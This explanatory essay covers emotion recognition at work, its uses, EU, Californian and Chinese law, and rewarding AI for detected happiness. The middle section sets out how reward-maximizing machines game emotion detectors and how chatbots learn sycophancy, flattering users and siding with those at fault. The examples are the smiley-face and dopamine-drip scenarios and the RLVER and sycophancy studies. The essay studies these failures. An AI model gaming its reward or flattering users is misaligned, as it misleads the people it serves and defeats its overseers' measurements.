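| Unhappy calls without a smile | 80 of 100 | 15 of 100 |

The worker now smiles more than twice as often but is no happier. A smile has become almost no evidence of how the worker feels, because the worker is content in close to half of the calls with a smile, and in half of all calls. A better camera would detect the extra smiles more accurately, but it would not make them better evidence.

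The software can still detect people who fail to perform. In the example, 15 of the 20 calls without a smile are unhappy, compared with 80 of 120 before, so a missing smile is now a slightly better sign of unhappiness. But the people the software exposes may be those who find performing hardest. A disabled participant in the survey by Corvite and colleagues expected to spend "a massive amount of energy masking" and to be flagged constantly if the masking failed.

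The aide described a pregnant colleague in a similar position. When the employer raised concerns about the colleague's negative emotions and lack of warmth toward patients, she felt forced to explain them by revealing her pregnancy. The employer later told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left. The reading seriously harmed her even though it may have been correct.

When HireVue analyzed job applicants' faces, universities were already training students in how to look and speak for its interviews, according to the Press Herald. A model trained before this coaching began may give students higher scores because they were coached.

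### Where the case for use is strongest

Business groups that oppose the California bill told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill might prohibit useful tools, including in-vehicle systems that detect unsafe driving and audio systems that detect shouting or calls for help. Both aims are reasonable, but neither requires software to infer an emotion. For example, a security guard can find out why someone is shouting after a microphone detects it. Oakland Privacy, which supports the bill, argued that employers could achieve such aims equally well by other methods.

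The case for monitoring internal states is stronger for driver fatigue. Tired drivers may not notice how tired they are, and a mistake can kill someone. Fatigue is also easier to check than anger, because researchers can test whether high readings precede slow reactions, drifting out of a lane or falling asleep. They do not have to rely entirely on the driver's own report, as they would for a label such as "afraid".

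One product of this kind is SmartCap, a headband that measures brain waves and warns the wearer of fatigue. Its seller Wenco, which supplies mining companies, claims that it is highly accurate. A false alarm does little harm if the headband only tells a driver to take a break. But Wenco also says that the customer, usually the employer, owns the data. Workers who fear a record of their tiredness have a reason not to wear the headband properly, which would make it less useful for safety.

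People who cannot speak may also benefit, because their caregivers already have to rely on faces, sounds and movements. Pain detection in dementia is the best-developed example. For other feelings, software would probably need to learn how each person expresses them from caregivers who know that person well, since a movement that means pleasure for one person may mean distress for another.

Aids for blind people need much less from the software. Someone who asks Seeing AI about a friend's face wants to know roughly what a sighted person would see. "She is smiling" is enough, and the user can judge what she feels from that and the conversation. The friend has not chosen to be analyzed, but anyone else in the room would see the same smile.

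People can also choose to monitor themselves. One of Corvite and colleagues' participants, who has a mental health condition, thought a system might detect a relapse of obsessive-compulsive disorder early enough for them to act on it. When only the user sees the result, they have less reason to fake a smile than when an employer sees it. Users can also correct the system when it is wrong, and the developer can use those corrections to test and improve it.

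An employer cannot create these conditions just by asking for a signature. Of the six monitored workers, only the call-center worker whose employer used webcams said his employer had asked for consent. He and his colleagues felt they had to sign to keep their jobs, and one colleague who did not sign had to leave. By contrast, a social worker in the same study did not object to staff surveys about feelings, because she could decide whether to answer and how much to say.

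## Rewarding a machine for the happiness it detects

Engineers could train an AI system by rewarding it for the happiness it detects in people. The system could then learn to produce more signs of happiness without making people happier, just as an employer who rewards workers for smiling gets more smiles but not necessarily happier workers. Researchers have argued about this kind of training since the early 2000s, and several groups have now tried versions of it.

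### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to make future machines safe even if they became far more intelligent than people. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics would always be ambiguous, and that machines should instead feel "unconditional love for all humans". He proposed that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then permanently wire these detectors into more complex machines as a source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. Training a system to get more of a numerical reward is called *reinforcement learning*.

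Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected on a mailing list in 2003 that a euphoria-inducing drug would satisfy such a detector, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He gave a more famous version in a 2008 book chapter, which Loosemore (2014) quotes in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. If a superintelligent machine got its reward from a network trained to recognize smiling faces, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" The machine would seem to work well during development, when it could get smiles only by pleasing people.

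In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent machine would come to connect happiness with family, food, freedom, friends and similar things, much as a baby's simple responses to warmth and milk grow into love for its mother. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording". In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called Yudkowsky's scenario contradictory because the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a smiley from a human face.

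Yudkowsky (2006) replied in a mailing-list thread, *Two draft papers*, that a machine does not inspect its own code and reject it if it does the wrong thing. Even a machine that can distinguish a smiley from a person will be rewarded for smileys if the detector that supplies its reward gives them a high score.

In the same thread, Hibbard (2006) gave up the permanently fixed detector. In his revised design, from 2004, the machine keeps learning what counts as happiness and is rewarded when people agree that it has got this right. Since almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley is not a human, the machine would learn this too. Yudkowsky thought the revision only moved the problem, because the machine could now fill the galaxy with tiny speakers saying "Yes! Good job!"

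Loosemore sided with Hibbard and argued that programmers could require a machine to check its plans with them. Yudkowsky had worried that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains, but Loosemore asked why it would do that before checking with them. This is a fair point if the machine must get permission before it acts, because that rule limits its actions instead of giving it another score to maximize. But the safety then comes from the rule, and maximizing detected happiness alone would still be unsafe.

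### The argument in steps

The objection does not depend on smileys. It can be stated more generally:

1. The machine chooses whichever action it expects to produce the highest reading.
2. In the training cases, high readings went with felt pleasure.
3. Some other possible actions produce even higher readings with little or no pleasure.
4. A sufficiently capable machine will find such an action and be able to carry it out.
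5. It will therefore choose that action over pleasing people.

Suppose a machine has two possible actions.

| Action | Change in pleasure | Change in reading |
|---|---|---|
| Help someone | +1 | +1 |
| Trigger the detector | 0 | +5 |

If the machine can only help people during training, the detector will look perfect. Once it can also trigger the detector without helping anyone, it will always do that. Over 100 actions, the readings will add up to 500, instead of the 100 they would reach if it helped people, while pleasure will not increase at all. Engineers who looked only at the readings would think the machine had become five times as helpful.

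High average accuracy does little to stop a machine from choosing actions that the detector overrates. Suppose the machine can choose among 1,000 actions. The detector is right about 999 of them, each of which raises pleasure by at most 1, but the last raises the reading by 5 and pleasure by 0. A machine that maximizes the reading would take that last action every time, while one that chose at random would take it once in 1,000 times on average.

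But choosing by an imperfect reading can also work reasonably well. Suppose each reading is the sum of pleasure and an unrelated error, and both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. Then

expected pleasure = reading × V(pleasure) / [V(pleasure) + V(error)],

where V is the variance. If the two variances are equal, an option with a reading of 2 gives an expected pleasure of 1. Higher readings still mean more pleasure, though only half as much as they suggest. A film studio that picks the best of ten trailers by viewers' smiles may be in this position. The formula stops working when some options have errors much larger than the rest, as triggering the detector does in the table. The danger therefore depends on whether such options exist and whether the machine can reach them.

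### What better detection would change

Better detection would weaken the third step. If engineers improved the detector so that triggering it raised the reading by only 0.5, the machine would help people instead. But they would have to do the same for every action the machine might discover, including those nobody had thought of. They could not do this with cameras and microphones alone, because people who look and sound the same can feel differently.

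Even with a perfect detector of momentary pleasure, which smileys and mannequins could not fool, engineers would have to decide what the machine should maximize. Hibbard warned in 2001 that a machine that maximized average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. For example, if three people's happiness is 8, 7 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, the third person's death raises the average from 5.7 to 7.5. In 2006, Hibbard suggested counting the dead as maximally unhappy, so that the death would instead lower the average to 5. The death would also lower total happiness, but a machine that maximized the total might create huge numbers of people who are barely happy.

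Rewarding a machine only for the happiness it detects now also leaves out later effects. The machine would administer a drug that adds 5 points of pleasure today and takes away 10 tomorrow, which is a bad choice even if pleasure is all that matters.

A machine could also produce real, lasting pleasure in a way that many people would reject. Loosemore discusses a scenario from the psychologist Gary Marcus, in which a computer programmed to maximize human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. If the drip worked, a perfect detector would give the result a very high score. People who value only pleasure might accept this. Others would object that nobody had consented or that a good life includes more than pleasure, and better measurement can't settle that disagreement.

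Hibbard later found a similar flaw in his own proposal. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, and called the smiley-face argument "moot" because this was the true error. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, he instead proposed judging possible futures by people's present values. One system learns a model of the world, including what each person values, without acting on it. A second system simulates each person as they are now, shows the simulation a possible future, and asks it to rate that future from 0 to 1. The design gives extra weight to improving the lives of the worst off.

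Suppose the machine could change a keen gardener into someone who loves staring at a wall.

| Future | Rating by the gardener as they would be then | Rating by the gardener as they are now |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps gardening | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Altered to love staring at a wall | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Only a machine that used the first column of ratings would alter the gardener. But a machine that used the second might also reject changes that people would later be glad of, such as learning to enjoy music they now find dull. Hibbard proposed updating the model periodically, which would allow for changes in people's values.

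The new design simulates asking people for their opinion instead of rewarding the machine for the happiness it detects in faces or voices. The simulation would need to predict people's answers very accurately.

### Facial reactions and chat sentiment as rewards

The experiments so far have used much weaker systems, which can draw sketches or hold conversations but can't rewire anyone's brain. In *Learning via Social Awareness*, Jaques and colleagues (2018) recorded people's facial expressions as they looked at sketches drawn by a neural network. They then trained the network to produce sketches that it predicted would get more positive expressions. In later tests, viewers reacted more positively to the new sketches and rated them more highly. If the network had only learned to provoke awkward smiles, the ratings, which weren't used in training, would probably not have improved.

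In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues used smiles as evidence of a program's progress, without making smiles its goal. People watched the program play a game badly, and a neural network learned to estimate from their faces how well the program was doing. The researchers used live reactions to improve the program's play, and also applied the network to a robot's movements in a different task. Because the game had its own scoring rules, they could check whether the program had improved.

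In a 2019 paper, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on recorded conversations. One reward was how positive the user's messages sounded. In live conversations with people, their method did better than earlier ways of learning from recorded data.

The method includes a common protection against gaming the reward, which is to penalize a model for moving too far from its original behavior. In simplified form, the model maximizes

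reward − c × log[p(new) / p(original)],

where p(new) and p(original) are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to a reply, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a strange reply earns a reward of 5, but the original model would have produced it only once in 1,000 times. If the new model produces it half the time and c is 1, the penalty is 6.2 and the result is −1.2. A helpful reply that earns 1 and goes from a probability of 0.4 to 0.5 has a penalty of only 0.2, so it does better. This makes extreme replies less attractive, but it offers little protection against flattery that the original model already produced often.

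### A simulated user's feelings

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese technology company Tencent, trained a model using a simulated user's emotions as the reward. The language model DeepSeek-V3 played users who each had a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After each reply from the model in training, the simulated user explained how the reply made them feel and updated an emotion score on a scale of 0 to 100. The final score, divided by 100, was the reward for the whole conversation.

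The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 such scenarios. The table shows its results before training and after the most successful version of training, in which the model wrote out its reasoning before each reply.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average emotion score in supportive conversations | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Conversations that reached the top score | 2% | 42% |
| Conversations that ended below 10 | 76% | 9% |
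| Average emotion score in everyday chat | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics problems solved | 77.8% | 76.6% |

In supportive conversations, the small model came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.4, and it lost little of its mathematical ability. But DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so the small model may partly have learned what DeepSeek-V3 responds to. A language model also judged the small model's conversational skills, such as depth of empathy and insight. Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because the simulator derives it through stated reasoning steps. Those steps make the score easier to inspect, but they do not show that a real person would feel better.

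The researchers checked for one kind of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Longer replies did not explain the higher scores, so the model was probably not just being wordy, but this check could not detect flattery. Versions trained without written reasoning tended to settle on generic comfort, such as "I'm here for you", and still scored as high as 68.3.

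The best model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 when the simulated user was more reserved and demanding. Some of the original gain may therefore have been specific to the simulator, although demanding users would be harder for any model to please. A model trained with the demanding user scored lower on both tests (66.4 and 44.7). Wang and colleagues suggest that such users gave too little feedback for the model to learn from. A trial in which real users reported how they felt before and after talking to the model would be more informative than another simulator.

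### Agreeing with users who are in the wrong

The most common form of gaming in today's chatbots is probably *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains how training can cause it. Companies often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to give agreement high scores, and the chatbot learns to agree even when the user is wrong.

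*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) studies a chatbot trained to be empathetic, with users' satisfaction as its reward. Some users want validation, but the model can't see which ones. Training lowered its standard for siding with users in general, though it could still distinguish those who were at fault from those who were not. When the researchers made the type of user visible, the model instead learned to target particular users.

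To see why the lower standard matters, suppose a model scores how justified each user's behavior was. The scores are normally distributed around 2 for users who are not at fault and around 0 for users who are, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The model endorses every user who scores above a threshold, and training lowers that threshold from 1 to 0.

| Users | Endorsed before training | Endorsed after training |
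|---|---|---|
| Not at fault | 84% | 98% |
| At fault | 16% | 50% |

The model now tells half of the users who are at fault that they were right. A test of its ability to distinguish the two groups would not reveal this, because that ability has not changed.

Better emotion detection would not solve this problem. Someone who has treated a friend badly may really feel better after a chatbot takes their side, and a perfect detector would detect that. The harm might come later, when they don't apologize and lose the friend.

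*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes reducing a chatbot's reward when the sentiment of its reply is too similar to that of the user's message:

reward = helpfulness − 0.1 × max(0, similarity − 0.3).

A reply with a similarity of 0.8 would lose 0.05 points. This might discourage a chatbot from answering despair with more despair. But it could also penalize a warm reply to good news, while a calm message telling an angry user that they were right might not be penalized. Developers could test for the harm more directly by asking users some weeks later how things turned out, though this would give them far less training data than scoring every reply.

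## What the law forbids, permits and requires

An employer in France may not use software to detect anger in a call-center worker's voice, but may use the same software on the customer. California will ban the use of such software on employees from January 2027. In China, a company that runs an AI companion must respond when a user shows extreme emotions, which it can hardly do without detecting them. All three sets of rules deal more with who may read whose emotions than with how accurate the readings must be.

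### How the EU defines emotion recognition

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. It defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people "on the basis of their biometric data". *Biometric data* are personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics. They can come from a person's face, voice, gestures, gait, heartbeat, brain waves or typing rhythm, but not from the words a person writes.

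The definition also excludes physical states, such as pain and fatigue, and the mere detection of obvious expressions, such as a smile, a frown or a raised voice. But it applies when a system uses such an expression to infer an emotion.

So the law distinguishes physical signs from the feelings inferred from them. Software counts as emotion recognition if it reports that a worker is frustrated, but not if it reports only that the worker's voice rose. A vendor probably couldn't avoid the law by claiming to predict only how the worker would sound to a listener. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the Act, count finding that a person is showing an angry attitude as inferring emotion.

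Other boundaries are less clear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that pain and fatigue produce expressions easily mistaken for emotions, and that the Act does not say whether a mood is an emotion. Pain is especially hard to classify because its standard medical definition describes it as partly an emotional experience.

### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and it covers companies that sell such systems for this purpose as well as employers and schools that use them.

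The Commission interprets both the workplace and education settings broadly. A workplace can be an office, a shop, a car or a video call, and the ban protects contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. It applies from recruitment to dismissal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, so an employer may not analyze applicants' emotions in a job interview. In education, the ban covers students of all ages, online courses and admissions tests.

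The exceptions for medical and safety uses are narrow. A medical use requires a device with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. A safety use must protect life or health, so preventing theft does not qualify. The employer must also check whether a less intrusive method would work, and may not reuse the data for anything else.

The Commission says that software for detecting burnout or depression among staff remains illegal, as does general monitoring of stress. An employer may measure the stress of someone who operates dangerous machines, but may not use the results to judge that person's performance. Member states may protect workers further, for example by removing the medical exception.

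The table shows how the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat some hard cases.

| Use | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting how often a news presenter smiles | Not emotion recognition | Detects only a movement |
| Inferring from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy | Illegal | Infers an emotion at work |
| Warning a pilot or driver of fatigue | Not emotion recognition | Fatigue is a physical state |
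| Inferring emotion from written text alone | Outside the ban | Text is not biometric data |
| Inferring an employee's emotions from typing rhythm | Illegal | Typing rhythm is biometric data |
| Tracking call-center workers' anger | Illegal, with a possible exception for training | Infers emotions at work |
| Tracking call-center customers' anger | Outside the ban, but high-risk | The customers are not at work |
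| Tracking students' eyes in an online exam to catch cheating | Outside the ban | Infers no emotion |
| Using the same eye tracking to detect anxiety | Illegal | Infers emotions in education |
| Learning a language privately with an app that reads emotions | Outside the ban, but high-risk | No school is involved |
| Requiring students to use that app | Illegal | A school imposes it |

The exception for training has a weak legal basis. The Commission's guidelines would let a call center analyze workers' emotions to help them improve, provided that the results do not reach human resources staff or affect the employment relationship. But Technology's Legal Edge observes that this exception does not appear in the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union could reject the exception.

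Call center recordings include both the customer and the worker. The Commission considers software aimed at the public to be outside the ban even if it sometimes picks up employees' emotions too, as long as employees are not its target. The company must still take precautions and make sure that employees do not suffer as a result. A call center that analyzes only its customers would therefore do best to separate the two voices first and discard the worker's.

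### Why text is outside the ban

Under the Commission's interpretation, a manager may use software to label an employee's emails "resentful", but not to infer resentment from how hard or fast the employee types. This is odd if the aim is to protect people's inner lives, since an email can reveal far more about them than how they type.

The ban in Article 5(1)(f) refers to AI systems that infer emotions and does not mention biometric data. The Commission limits it to systems that use biometric data, to keep it consistent with the Act's definition of emotion recognition. A court could disagree, and many companies that analyze staff messages for emotion would then be breaking the law.

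The limit may also let employers avoid the ban. A call center could transcribe its calls and analyze only the words. It is uncertain whether this would be legal, because the words still come from a recording of a voice. The readings might also become more accurate, since El-Tawil and colleagues found that models given a transcript were better than a voice model at predicting how pleasant the speakers' feelings were.

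Text analysis can still fall under other parts of the Act. Software that monitors or evaluates workers' behavior is high-risk whether or not it uses biometric data, so a tool that scores employees' emails for a performance review would probably face the same duties as other high-risk systems.

### What high-risk status requires

Emotion recognition based on biometric data is generally legal outside work and education, but the Act classifies it as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it published for consultation in May, give several examples:

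- a call-center system that infers customers' satisfaction or anger from their voices
- cameras that look for an aggressive mood in a concert audience by screening individuals
- police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture"
- a game that measures players' excitement and frustration to improve the product
- a smartwatch that tells its wearer whether they seem sad or bored, even if nobody else sees the result

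An AI companion that only exchanges text with its user is not high-risk on this basis, but one that infers emotions from the user's voice or face could be.

Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. They must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. This could be the most useful requirement for anyone who wants to know whether a product works. But the Act does not specify what emotion software's output should be compared with, so a vendor might report only how often its labels match those of paid observers. Regulators could fix this by requiring a comparison with self-reports wherever people can give them.

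### What people must be told

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(3) has required organizations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what this duty involves. People must get the information by the time they are first exposed to the system, in a clear form that is accessible to people with disabilities. For example, a video game could show a message before it starts that it records the player's face to capture emotions. The duty also covers software that analyzes recordings afterwards. Some lawful police uses are exempt.

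The notice can be very short. Article 50(3) does not require an organization to say why it is analyzing people's emotions, although data-protection law may. Article 50(3) also does not give people a right to refuse. Someone who calls an insurer about a claim may hear that software is analyzing their emotions and have no other way to reach the company.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The high-risk duties were also due to start on August 2, 2026, and some news reports still give that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as emotion recognition software. One stated reason was that technical standards were late. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers rushed the amendment through so it would take effect before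 the August deadline. The amendment kept the ban on emotion recognition and did not delay the duty to inform people.

| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education | February 2, 2025 |
| Duty to inform people | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI covered by EU product-safety law | August 2, 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | August 2, 2030 |

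A call center that analyzes customers' voices must therefore tell them so now, but its supplier does not have to meet the Act's accuracy requirement until December 2027. That requirement is one of the high-risk duties, which apply to a system already on the market by that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that sells its voice software before then and makes only minor updates could stay exempt indefinitely, unless public authorities are meant to use the product.

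The amendment also gave the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If a company built a voice assistant on its own model and the assistant inferred users' emotions, the AI Office would normally supervise it instead of a national regulator.

### Fines under the AI Act

Article 99 sets the maximum fine for violating the ban at €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaching the high-risk or information duties is €15 million or 3 percent.

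The 2026 amendment reduced the second pair of limits, but not the first, for "small mid-caps", which are companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized. They have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. If they breach the high-risk or information duties, the lower of the two amounts applies.

| Violation | Maximum for a company with €2 billion in turnover | Maximum for a small mid-cap with €100 million in turnover |
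|---|---|---|
| Reading employees' or students' emotions illegally | €140 million | €35 million |
| Breaking the high-risk or information duties | €60 million | €3 million |

The smaller company in this example could pay more than ten times as much for reading its employees' emotions as for failing to tell customers that it reads theirs.

### Data-protection law

In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data-protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints for using software to analyze recorded customer-service calls, including the emotions of customers and employees. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority found that the bank had violated several principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and ordered it to stop analyzing emotions in voices. The authority also said the bank needed to weigh its interests against those of employees separately,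 because employees are in a subordinate position and therefore vulnerable.

The authority treated the voice analysis as ordinary personal data rather than biometric data. The GDPR's special rules for biometric data apply only when an organization processes the data to identify a particular person, and the bank could estimate a speaker's mood without identifying anyone by voice. The AI Act's definition of biometric data has no such condition. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under the Act's preamble, biometric data should be interpreted in light of the GDPR. If a court adopted the GDPR's condition, many emotion recognition systems could fall outside the Act's ban.

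The GDPR's general rules cover any personal data, including text. An employer that labels staff emails by emotion may fall outside the AI Act's ban, but it still needs a legal basis for the analysis and must tell employees. This protects employees less than a ban would, because an employer can argue that its interests outweigh the intrusion. After the Hungarian decision, that argument would be hard to make for routine mood monitoring.

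Britain's Information Commissioner's Office issued a more general warning in October 2022. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said that emotion analysis technologies were immature and might never work, and that the office had not yet seen any that complied with data-protection law. The office did not ban the technologies, but it told organizations to assess the risks to the public before using them.

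The Dutch data-protection authority has interpreted the AI Act's ban as including the detection of intentions. Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions, although the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes both. Under the Dutch interpretation, it would be illegal for a company to use software that analysed employees' faces in meetings for signs that they planned to resign, even if the software never named an emotion.

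### California's AB 1883

California's workplace surveillance bill, AB 1883, became law on September 30, 2026 (text at CalMatters' Digital Democracy). It prohibits employers, including state and local governments, from using AI surveillance tools to recognize, infer or predict employees' emotional states, or to collect data from their nervous systems. It starts to apply on January 1, 2027, because new California laws take effect on January 1 unless they say otherwise (California Employment Law Report, *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk*, 2026).

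California's AB 1883 covers more than biometric data, unlike the ban in the EU's AI Act. Its definition of a surveillance tool includes systems that collect employees' communications, so it appears to prohibit employers from using AI to infer emotions from emails or chat messages.

It is weaker in other ways. It allows employers to use surveillance tools "to ensure safety" without requiring, as the Commission does, that no less intrusive method would work. A company might argue that it monitors stress to prevent accidents, and a court would have to decide how far the exemption extends. The exemption would matter to mining companies that use headbands to detect fatigue, because the headbands measure brain waves and so collect nervous-system data.

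There is also an exemption for work on aircraft and on products for defense, national security or space, but only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with federal law or a binding federal contract.

| | EU ban | AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Workers, job applicants and students | Employees |
| Data covered | Biometric data, according to the Commission | Any employee data that a surveillance tool collects |
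| Emotions inferred from text alone | Outside the ban | Apparently illegal |
| Exceptions | Medical and safety reasons | Safety, and some federally required aerospace and defense uses |
| Applies to sellers | Yes | No, only to employers |
| Maximum fine or penalty | €35 million or 7 percent of turnover | $500 per violation |
| Start date | February 2, 2025 | January 1, 2027 |

The law defines an employee as a person whom an employer employs, which does not seem to include job applicants. An employer in California might therefore still be allowed to analyze an applicant's face or voice during an interview, as HireVue's customers once did, if no other law forbids it.

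The $500 penalty is much smaller than the EU's fines, but Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* warns that it could add up if each employee or each use counts as a separate violation. For a call center that monitors 200 workers on 250 days a year, the maximum would be $100,000 if each worker counts as one violation, or $25 million if each worker counts once a day. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law and ask a court to order an employer to stop.

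Lawmakers narrowed the bill considerably before passing it. Earlier versions would also have restricted facial and gait recognition and let employees sue employers over violations. Without that right to sue, enforcement depends much more on whether public officials choose to bring cases.

### China's rules for AI companions

While California and the EU try to stop employers from reading emotions, China's rules on human-like AI services push companies to notice emotions in their users. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a December 2025 draft told providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were on the product, while protecting their privacy. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* adds that the draft required providers to be able to identify a user's state and to intervene when they detected extreme emotions or signs of addiction.

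Five government bodies issued the final measures on April 10, 2026, and these took effect on July 15. They apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual companions. Customer service, work assistants and educational services are excluded if they do not offer this kind of interaction. The summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) does not list a general duty to assess every user's emotions. Instead, it describes what providers must do in particular situations:

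- If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help.
- If it detects a threat to life, such as suicidal intent, or a risk of major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.
- If a user seems excessively dependent, the service must remind them that they are talking to an AI. It must also display reminders after every two hours of continuous use.

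Providers still need a way to recognize these situations, and the safety assessments they submit to the authorities must cover how they identify users in extreme states. But looking for a few serious signs is less intrusive than continuously recording everyone's mood.

It is also more realistic, though false alarms will be common. Suppose a service has 100,000 users in a month, of whom 100 are in a crisis. Its software detects 90 of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, or 4,995 people. Fewer than 2 percent of the 5,085 people it flags are in a crisis. Suggesting a helpline to all of them would do little harm, but calling all their families would seriously invade their privacy, so it makes sense that the measures reserve this step for stronger evidence of danger.

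The measures also forbid services from catering excessively to users, manipulating them emotionally or encouraging them to become dependent. A chatbot trained to maximize the positive feelings it detects could easily violate these rules, even if its users enjoyed every conversation. The fines are small compared with the EU's, reaching at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation harms someone's life or health. But regulators can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which would matter far more to a large company.

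### Inaccurate, or wrong even if accurate?

The two main arguments for banning emotion recognition are that it does not work well enough and that some people should not be able to read others' emotions, however well the software works. Both appear in Recital 44 of the AI Act, the part of the preamble that explains the ban.

The recital's scientific argument closely follows the critique that Barrett and colleagues published in 2019. According to the recital, expressions vary across cultures and situations, and even within one person. It lists "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" as key shortcomings. These are three of the four criteria used in the 2019 review, in the same order. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also cite the review in a footnote.

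The recital goes further than the review in some respects. Barrett and colleagues examined facial movements, while the recital covers AI systems that infer emotions from any source, including voice and heart rate. They rated the specificity of adults' spontaneous expressions as unknown, but the recital says specificity is lacking. The recital also omits their fourth criterion, validity. Its overall conclusion is still reasonable, because later studies of voices and wearable sensors have found similar problems.

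Inaccuracy does not explain where the EU drew the boundaries of its ban. The ban covers software that analyzes employees but not customers, though the software is no more accurate on customers. The Commission leaves out readings of text, which can also be badly wrong. Medical uses are exempt, even though a false reading may do more harm in medicine than in most offices.

The imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and students, explains these boundaries better. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it the main reason for the ban. A shopper who objects to being analyzed can often go elsewhere, while an employee may have to accept the software to keep their job. Medical uses may benefit patients enough to justify the intrusion. The exclusion of text is harder to defend on this basis, because employees have no more power to refuse analysis of their emails than of their faces.

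Emotion recognition can harm people even when it is accurate. Suppose an employer used a perfect detector to learn how afraid each worker was of losing their job, and offered the smallest raises to the most frightened. Those workers would be worse off because the readings were correct, so anyone who opposed emotion recognition only because it is inaccurate would have no grounds to object.

Software can monitor workers more thoroughly than a manager can, which is a reason to ban automated emotion recognition at work without outlawing the face-reading that managers have always done. It can analyze every call for years, compare everyone's scores and keep the results for a dismissal hearing, while a manager notices a worker's expression occasionally and may forget it by the next day. A critic could object with some force to treating the two differently, since managers can certainly be biased.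 But workers can argue with a manager's impression more easily than with a number whose origin neither of them understands.

A ban prevents some uses that could benefit workers. Some workers would like help with stress or depression, and software might eventually detect that they need it. The Commission's guidelines prohibit this use even if the employer's intentions are good. Employers can still offer confidential surveys or counseling, and workers can monitor themselves with devices whose results the employer cannot see. These alternatives preserve much of the possible benefit, but they would miss people who do not realize they need help.

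Inaccuracy is a better reason for requiring evidence than for a permanent ban. Inaccuracy matters most where people use emotion recognition willingly, as with a smartwatch that estimates its owner's emotions. There is little reason to forbid an adult to buy one, but its maker should have to show that the readings match what wearers say they feel more closely than a guess based on each wearer's usual mood would. Even if a watch passed that test, there would still be a case for keeping an employer from reading it.
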